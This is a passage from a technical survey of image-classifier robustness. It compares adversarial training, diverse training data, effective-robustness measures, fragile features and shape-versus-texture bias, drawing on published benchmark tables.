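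Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) found the same separation in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*. They measured the share of ImageNet accuracy that a network keeps on natural shifts, including sketches and other renditions, and on artificial ones such as noise, blur and stylized images.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept, natural | Share kept, artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
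| ResNet-34, ordinary | 73.3% | 42% | 47% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained and smoothed | 44.3% | 39% | 65% |
| EfficientNet-L2, 300 million extra images | 88.3% | 81% | 82% |
| CLIP, large version | 75.5% | 94% | 68% |

The adversarially trained network is much more robust to artificial changes than to natural ones, and the reverse is true of CLIP. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) trained more than 31,000 networks, tested them on 172 pairs of datasets, and similarly concluded that generalization to new data has many facets. Any single score is therefore probably a poor substitute for the others.

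### Robust accuracy on shifted images

Developers who use adversarial training will also want to know whether the network still resists attacks on new images. *RobustBench* tested this by attacking CIFAR-10 networks on three other test sets: CIFAR-10.1, a new sample of similar photographs; CINIC-10, which uses a different image source; and CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted images. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on the other sets. They tended to have higher clean accuracy on those sets too, though they often already had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

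Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, repeated the analysis with 706 robust networks. According to the OODRobustBench website, the earlier trend was based on 39 networks with similar architectures. For each dataset, the new benchmark combines four sets of images from other sources with the 15 common corruptions, giving equal weight to the two groups. The researchers attacked the shifted images with the same kind of perturbation and the same limit as in training. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so they used an attack about 32 times faster that gives similar results.

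On average, robust accuracy fell by 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ changes, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 changes, and 27 points for ImageNet networks. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's ranking for common corruptions, had no adversarial training.

| Network | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Clean, shifted | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, shifted |
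|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, WRN-70-16, 2023 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| Rebuffi, WRN-70-16, 2021 | 92.2% | 74.8% | 66.7% | 42.6% |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10, 2019 | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| Single-step training, ResNet-18, 2020 | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |
| CARD-Deck, 2021 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Li and colleagues see diminishing returns in such figures because the most robust networks lose the most percentage points. But the top network keeps a larger share of its robust accuracy (63%) than the single-step network does (58%). Its lead of 27 points on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 19 on the shifted images, so roughly 70% of the improvement remains.

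Some failures were much more severe than the averages. Robust accuracy fell by 30 points in fog, 32 with changed contrast and 38 on renditions of CIFAR-10 classes. One adversarially trained network from 2022 lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9.

For most shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted images rises linearly with robust accuracy on the original images. Extending the line to 100% robust accuracy on the original test set gives a predicted ceiling of 66% on shifted images for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, and 43% for ImageNet. These ceilings are rough because they extrapolate far beyond any network measured, and because the line fits worst for some of the shifts that cause the largest losses, including fog and contrast. On ImageNet in fog, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on the original images came with a gain of only about one point on the foggy images.

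Adversarial training with stronger augmentation than random crops raised robust accuracy on shifted images. But for every augmentation tested except TrivialAugment, the gain was smaller than the improvement on the original images predicted. Extra training data raised both robust accuracy and the amount by which it exceeded the level predicted from the original images. On shifted images, adding generated training images worked about as well as adding real ones.

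Changing the type of attack can be just as damaging. Networks that resist ℓ∞ attacks up to one limit usually also resist larger ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks to some degree, but their resistance to attacks that warp the image was almost unrelated to their ordinary robust accuracy.

### New domains and a new hospital

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind left out of training. One of their datasets, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, so a network might train on the first three and be tested on sketches. Another, TerraIncognita, contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at different locations. The researchers started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and gave equal weight to clean images and images altered by PGD,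 with the alterations kept within a small ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Clean on new domain, ordinary training | Clean on new domain, adversarial | Robust on training domains, adversarial | Robust on new domain, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | 58.9% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS | 74.6% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
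| TerraIncognita | 44.1% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |

The classifiers kept much of their robustness on the first three datasets but almost none on TerraIncognita. Low clean accuracy at the new camera locations explains only part of that loss, because robust accuracy there was only about a seventh of clean accuracy, compared with about three-quarters on the new domain in PACS.

Adversarial training made networks less accurate on unaltered images from new domains in all four cases. Accuracy fell slightly more on these images than on images from the training domains each time (on PACS, by 5 points compared with 2). This is good evidence that resistance to small changes does not by itself help a classifier recognize familiar objects in an unfamiliar style or place.

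Results were better on medical images. Alhamoud and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another. The PGD-trained network had a robust accuracy of 83.3% at the training hospitals and 61.0% at the new one, where the ordinary network had 0.1%. On clean images from the new hospital, the PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 91.4% and the ordinary network 93.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

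Similarity to the training images was a poor predictor of robustness on new images. Researchers used randomized smoothing to certify PACS networks against shifts of the image. By a standard measure, photographs were the domain least similar to the training domains, yet the guaranteed radius was larger on photographs than on the training domains.

### Perturbations and spurious correlations

A classifier can also fail on new photographs because it has learned a coincidental pattern in its training set. If most waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water, the classifier may rely on the background and mislabel a duck on grass. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found in 2022 that adversarial training can increase reliance on such spurious features. In January 2026, Wang, Pan and Wang worked out when this happens in a simple mathematical model (*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations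 on Distribution Robustness*).

The model has two labels and two features. The core feature always agrees with the label. The spurious feature agrees with it with probability ζ in training, but only half the time in the test. Each feature is a Gaussian number whose mean is positive or negative depending on the label it points to, and its separability m is the squared mean divided by the variance. A linear classifier combines the features, with a coefficient c for its trust in the spurious one. At c = 0 it ignores that feature, and at c = 1 it treats it as being as reliable as the core feature. Without perturbations, the most accurate classifier on the training data satisfies

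c = tanh( ½ ln(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − c·m₁m₂/(m₁ + c²m₂) )

where m₁ belongs to the core feature and m₂ to the spurious one. If both equal 1 and ζ is 0.95, c is about 0.76. This classifier is right 92% of the time when the features agree and 58% when they conflict. Its accuracy is 90% in training but 75% in the balanced test. Ignoring the spurious feature would have given 84% in both, so training rewards the wrong choice.

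Wang and colleagues then use this classifier to move every training example a small distance against its label, and fit a second classifier to the moved examples. In their theorem, they add terms for the perturbation to the equation above to get the second classifier's coefficient. When the perturbation budget is small, the effect on balanced accuracy depends on the strength of the coincidence and on which feature is easier to separate.

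| Training data | ℓ∞ perturbations | ℓ2 perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate correlation | Help in most cases | No consistent gain |
| Strong correlation, core feature easier | Can help | No consistent gain |
| Strong correlation, spurious feature easier | Hurt | Hurt |

A rough calculation suggests why. An ℓ∞ perturbation moves both features by the same amount, say 0.1. If ζ is 0.7, a spurious feature with a mean of 1 has an average signal towards the label of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The perturbation removes a quarter of that signal, compared with a tenth for a core feature with the same mean. If ζ is 0.95 and the spurious mean is 2, the average signal is 1.8 and the perturbation removes less than 6% of it, a smaller share than the core feature loses. An ℓ2 perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight, which largely cancels this difference.

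Experiments on artificial Gaussian data agreed with the theory, and so did adversarial training that recomputed the perturbations at every step. The study used no photographs. It is hard to measure how separable the object and its background are in a real dataset, so a developer could not easily tell which row of the table applies. The theory does explain how the same adversarial training method could help on one new source and hurt on another.

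### Diverse training data

CLIP, which matches images with captions, was the first network to do much better on many natural shifts than its ordinary accuracy predicted. Its accuracy fell by only about 6 points on ImageNetV2, half the usual drop. Its developers trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web, without adversarial training or augmentation aimed at robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested which part of this training setup was responsible for CLIP's robustness.

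To separate the effect of captions from that of images, researchers first recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one set of networks to match these photographs with their text, as CLIP does, and another to predict the class labels. Both sets followed nearly the same trend on new photographs, and neither approached CLIP's robustness.

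They then used more varied images but removed most of the language. They took a network pretrained on 15 million Flickr images with SimCLR, which learns to recognize two random augmentations of the same image as a pair, and continued its training on the 11% of images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness. SimCLR and related methods trained on ImageNet photographs had almost no effective robustness, so the difference came from the images rather than the augmentation or the type of loss.

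Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because its training distribution is more diverse. Their controlled experiments used small, fairly inaccurate networks, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of this robustness an open question.

A "diverse" training set may also be one that already contains images like those in the test. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that CLIP's training data may overlap with the test data in this way, because CLIP's gains on natural shifts did not carry over to the paper's other robustness tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) found that LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, contains closer matches to ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch (a set of drawings) than ImageNet's own training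 set does. Removing the closest matches did not destroy CLIP's performance.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that the earlier study's removal of close matches left millions of other drawings and paintings in the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. At least 7.9% of a deduplicated LAION, or 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. After the close matches were removed, the share in LAION was still at least 6.4%. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that their classifiers identified as photographs. This version did much worse on renditions, so a large part of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize to drawings came from training on drawings.

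This finding narrows the data explanation but does not refute it. It concerns renditions, not ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, where the test images are photographs too. And if a developer knows in advance that a classifier will see sketches, it matters little whether the classifier handles them through generalization or through training on them. Even then, the training data has to cover a broad range of images. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the training domains systematically and confirmed that a wider mixture helps. But adding some classes from a domain, such as sketches of a few animals, did not always help with other classes in that domain.

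For unaltered photographs from new sources, the evidence favours training on diverse data over either random augmentation or adversarial training. Diverse data doesn't replace adversarial training where someone may attack the classifier. The ordinary networks that Alhamoud and colleagues trained on several PACS domains had a robust accuracy below 2% even on those domains.

### Objections to effective robustness

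Much of this evidence depends on effective robustness, a score that a useless change to a classifier can raise. Fang and colleagues noticed this when they varied the wording of CLIP's class descriptions. Some wordings increased effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would have.

A network can gain effective robustness by guessing at random on some images. If a standard network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet and 64% on ImageNetV2 guessed on about 59% of images, its accuracy would fall to 31.5% and 26.5%. A network that Fang and colleagues trained on the captioned ImageNet photographs, which roughly follows the standard trend, scored 31.5% and 24.0%. The guessing network would thus gain about 2.5 points of effective robustness while losing more than half its accuracy. Taori and colleagues recommend also reporting relative robustness, which would show that guessing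 lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2.

The measure also depends on a reliable trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found strong correlations between the two across around 3,000 trained networks, but some datasets don't show this pattern. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases where one falls as the other rises. On ImageNet-A the trend bends sharply because the test set consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance, and above that level each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

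CLIP's small drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 may make it look more robust than it is when compared with standard ImageNet networks. ImageNet's test photographs come from the same source as those networks' training data, but they are already a new source for CLIP, so its drop is partly a difference between two unfamiliar test sets. The share of accuracy kept, which Feuer and colleagues use, has the same problem and does not correct for the trend either.

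A test set usually represents a single degree of shift, and a network that does well at one degree may do badly at the next. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of noise to handwritten digits, trained networks on clean digits and the mildest level, and selected the networks that did best at level 4. Ordinary ResNet-50s scored 97.4% at that level, 84.0% at level 5 and 54.8% at level 6. A form of MixUp raised a small network's accuracy at level 6 from 26.5% to 69.2%, but lowered ResNet-50's from 54.8% to 26.6%. CLIP models adapted to new tasks often reached near-perfect accuracy on the ordinary test images, but a mild shift of a kind rare in their pretraining data could reduce their accuracy more than that of networks trained from scratch.

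## What the errors show about the features classifiers use

Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy may use different information in a photograph, which helps explain why robustness on one test often fails to carry over to another. Search and augmentation give different kinds of evidence about which information a classifier uses.

### Diagnosis by search and by retraining

A search returns one misclassified image. The difference between this image and the original shows a direction in which the classifier is too sensitive, and the wrong label shows which class lies in that direction. Random changes would rarely reveal the same weakness. But one error isn't enough to determine how common the weakness is or which property of the image is involved.

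In an augmentation experiment, a researcher first chooses a kind of change to images, then trains one network with it and one without, and compares their accuracy on changed images. Training on random rotations and shifts raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on such images from 61% to 91%, so ordinary training evidently had not taught the network to ignore these changes. This conclusion applies to the whole test set, but the method can only test changes that someone has thought of.

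When a network's accuracy recovers, it may previously have lacked features that survive the change, or it may have had them but given them too little weight. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, using a ResNet-18 trained on 20 ImageNet classes. They froze all its filters and retrained only the scale and shift that each normalization layer applies to its signals, using images with one corruption at a time. Accuracy on that corruption rose from 43.0% to 77.3% for Gaussian blur and from 61.3% to 82.7% for speckle noise. For these corruptions, the filters' output therefore already contained much of the necessary information.

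### Training on relabelled adversarial images

Researchers can learn more from the errors that search finds by training classifiers on them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) to test whether adversarial perturbations are meaningless quirks of a network or contain information about the classes.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

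E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for each image:

E[ the smallest y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A fragile feature (they call it "non-robust") meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose that images of class +1 contain a faint fixed pattern that moves each of their 3,072 values up or down by two brightness steps, and that images of class −1 contain the reverse pattern. Everything else is independent noise of about 25 steps per value. Nobody would see the pattern, but a classifier that adds up the values with signs that match the class +1 pattern would make fewer than one error in 100,000 images. Its usefulness is 0.98. An attacker who may change each value by up to eight steps can reverse the pattern and triple its strength, which lowers the average to −2.9.

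To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as the next class in the list.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so that the network assigns the image to the target class.
4. Store the altered image with the target class as its label.
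5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original, unaltered test images.

To a person, the altered images look like mislabeled originals. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine groups of ImageNet animal classes, with an ℓ2 limit of 3.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Nine-class ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
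| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the visible object is almost unrelated to the label, so a network that learned only from visible objects would score around 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations might leak a little visible information about the target class, and Goh found in a follow-up that this accounts for a small amount of accuracy. The fixed rule removes this concern, because if every cat is labeled "deer", a network that learns from the visible cats will classify ordinary cats as deer and score close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy therefore has to come from the perturbations.

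We can infer that some perturbations contain patterns that predict the class of ordinary photographs, because what the second network learned works on photographs that neither network saw in training. What it learned therefore can't be only noise or memorized detail, even if the second network merely copied the first, whose attack produced the images.

### Removing the fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a training set without fragile features. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, adjusted another randomly chosen image until both produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network. The attacks in the table are PGD with ℓ2 limits.

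| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust, 0.25 | Robust, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

Training on the changed images gave some robustness even without any attack, so part of the weakness lies in the data. At the larger limit, though, this training still lacked most of the benefit of adversarial training.

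Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated this with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Ordinary supervised training on a set matched to a robust network gave a robust accuracy of 18.93% at the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, not far below the original figure, and 12.37% at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. They then tried three methods that learn without labels: contrastive learning, which matches augmented copies of an image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion. In the worst case, robust accuracy was 0.23%, so clean-looking training data is evidently not enough to make a network robust.

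Their main objection concerns the word "useful". They argue that a real feature should help under many methods of learning, as edges and colours do. They trained networks by each method on images that contained only robust or only fragile features, fitted a linear classifier to the result, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from natural images. The ratios for Tiny ImageNet include:

| Learning method | Robust features | Fragile features |
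|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for fragile ones. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one learning method, like a meaningless mark that an attacker plants in training images to trigger a label.

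This limits the original claim without refuting it. A method that learns without labels is unlikely to represent a faint pattern, since the pattern explains almost nothing about how the image looks. Low ratios would therefore be expected even if the pattern predicted the class perfectly, as in the example with two brightness steps. The patterns do predict labels on new photographs, but they are of little use except to a classifier trained on labels.

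It is also not settled that people are blind to these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, their guesses were right much more often than chance would predict. The paper also suggests that people may miss such features because their visual acuity is limited or because the features are spread over the whole picture.

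### Texture against shape

Fragile features are hard to name. Texture is a feature people can see, and Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, argued that convolutional networks depend on it too much. Their test images put two cues in conflict. Style transfer combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures from 16 categories, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. All four networks in the study had classified the source pictures correctly. The measure is

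shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

where answers that match neither cue don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. To check that the repainting had removed local cues, they used networks that process only small patches of an image. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels put the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images. When trained and tested on the repainted images, it did so for only 10.0%. Local detail is therefore often enough to classify ordinary ImageNet images, but the same ResNet-50 architecture learns to rely mostly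 on shape when texture doesn't predict the class in its training images.

Training on ordinary and repainted images together lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues credited the shape-based features, reasoning that noise and weather effects distort textures more than outlines. But repainting is also a strong augmentation, and that alone might explain the improvement.

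Mummadi and colleagues separated the two explanations by training networks on edge maps, line drawings that contain shape but no texture or painting style. They counted answers on 100 cue-conflict images and measured accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions. All the networks had about 87% accuracy on clean images.

| Images added to the ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corruptions |
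|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps made networks classify by shape more often than training on repainted photographs did, but it slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network classified by shape relatively rarely. Taking styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. The robustness therefore seems to come from the varied appearance of the training images, with the shape bias mostly a by-product.

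Later work also gives developers no good reason to aim for shape bias if they want robustness to noise. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes an augmentation that raises shape bias without improving robustness to corruptions, and treats it as a counterexample to a causal link between the two. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that higher shape bias usually came with better accuracy on images with changed styles and worse accuracy on noisy images.

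### Problems with the cue-conflict test

The texture bias itself is also in doubt. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so the texture cue covers more of the image than the shape cue. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have favoured shape.

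Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and converted images to grey to remove colour. Twenty people and several networks classified 800 images from 16 categories. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

| Viewer | Coarse shuffle (3 × 3) | Fine shuffle (6 × 6) | Less texture | No colour |
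|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy when the fine shuffle broke up local shapes than when smoothing reduced texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, but the two manipulations differ in strength. When the researchers measured them with almost the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced accuracy more. It is safer to compare models and people on the same manipulation, and those comparisons show that modern training closed much of the gap to people without a change of architecture. Modern training includes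 augmentations such as Cutout that resemble shuffled patches, so some of that gain may be specific to this test.

The cue that classifiers rely on most also depends on the task. ResNet-50s that Burgert and colleagues trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognize. Agreement among people asked to name the texture was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Convolutional networks that could choose from all their usual labels identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Shape bias hides such low accuracy because it is a ratio. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognizes 80% and 20%.

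Their replacement test uses separate images for shape and texture, from classes that people recognize easily by one or the other. It scores a network by how high the correct label ranks among all its labels, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on. On this test an ordinary ResNet-50 showed no texture preference (0.49, where 0.5 is neutral), compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

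The results for adversarial training also changed. On the cue-conflict images, 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s had a much stronger shape preference than the baseline. On the new images, the difference was not significant (p = 0.489), and adversarial training did not make networks better at recognizing either cue. This undermines the common view that such training teaches networks to recognize shapes, although a small effect could go undetected with 12 networks. Kim and colleagues had also expected adversarial training to have no effect, and they judged their benchmark partly by whether its results matched their expectations.

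### Do robust classifiers see what people see?

Adversarial training should remove fragile features that people can't see, so robust classifiers might categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* by searching for images on which two robust classifiers disagree.

They used four ImageNet classifiers, all trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 4/255: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L and two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. A search without gradients adjusted the 130 numbers that controlled the pictures from a GAN called BigGAN, to make this quantity as small as possible:

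−ln p₁(A | image) − ln p₂(B | image)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities, and A and B are different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". The sum is close to zero only if the first classifier is nearly certain of A and the second of B. There were six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, or 1,008 images in total. Sixty people then chose between A and B, with ten judgments for each image.

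Each classifier matched participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images that targeted it. For the same choices, the majority choice of the other participants matched each participant's 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem, because the two targeted classifiers always give opposite answers. Every human choice therefore agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over the four classifiers has to be about 50%, however human-like they are. The experiment could still have revealed one classifier that was much closer to people than the others, but none of the four stood out. In the researchers' simulations, a classifier that matched human judgments would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

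Images that targeted other classifiers are better evidence, because nothing pushes agreement on them towards 50%. The four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on these images. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that were not used to make the images.

| Comparison on the same images | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 81.3% |
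| One of the 17 classifiers and one person | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 classifiers | 67.2% |

Differences of opinion between people cannot explain a gap of 14 points. The classifiers' agreement with people had no significant correlation with their size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy. This is consistent with the objective of adversarial training, which specifies the correct answer only within a small distance of each training image. A generated picture that is half lion and half race car is much farther than that from any training image.

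The study included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it doesn't show that adversarial training fails to make classifiers' judgments more like people's. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments on small images in which people usually agreed with the robust classifier when it disagreed with an ordinary one. The study's own images were also chosen to make robust classifiers disagree, so agreement on everyday photographs is probably much higher.

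### Shared errors and private ones

An error that many independently trained classifiers make probably has a common cause, such as a pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained five architectures on the fixed-target images they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Networks that pick up the same fragile features thus tend to make the same errors.

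An error confined to one classifier may not involve any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations that work on one network and don't transfer to others. Training on images perturbed this way did not produce a good classifier. Such errors can occur where one network's boundary happens to pass close to an image. Under the half-space picture, we would expect this of any classifier that makes some errors in noise.

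Most collections of errors probably contain both kinds. The 17 robust classifiers agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people, so they don't all classify images in the same nonhuman way. But their errors aren't fully independent. The agreement between two classifiers was 67.2%, while a rough calculation puts it near 60% if each had departed from the human majority independently. Some images may be harder for everyone, which would also raise agreement.

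Errors that many classifiers share are evidence about the photographs only if the classifiers differ in relevant ways, such as their training objective. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3, all trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Researchers who compared only the three supervised networks might have blamed the photographs for errors that also depend on the training objective.

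A developer who finds an error can therefore test it on a second copy of the network trained from a different random start, then on another architecture, and then on a network trained with another objective. If the second copy doesn't make the error, the developer has little reason to look for a missing feature. The network still misclassified flies on flowers when other generators drew them, so that error passed a stricter test than most. If all the networks make the error, the data or the task is the likely cause, but the label needs checking too, because some of the altered CIFAR-10 images that the most robust network got wrong did look like another class to people.
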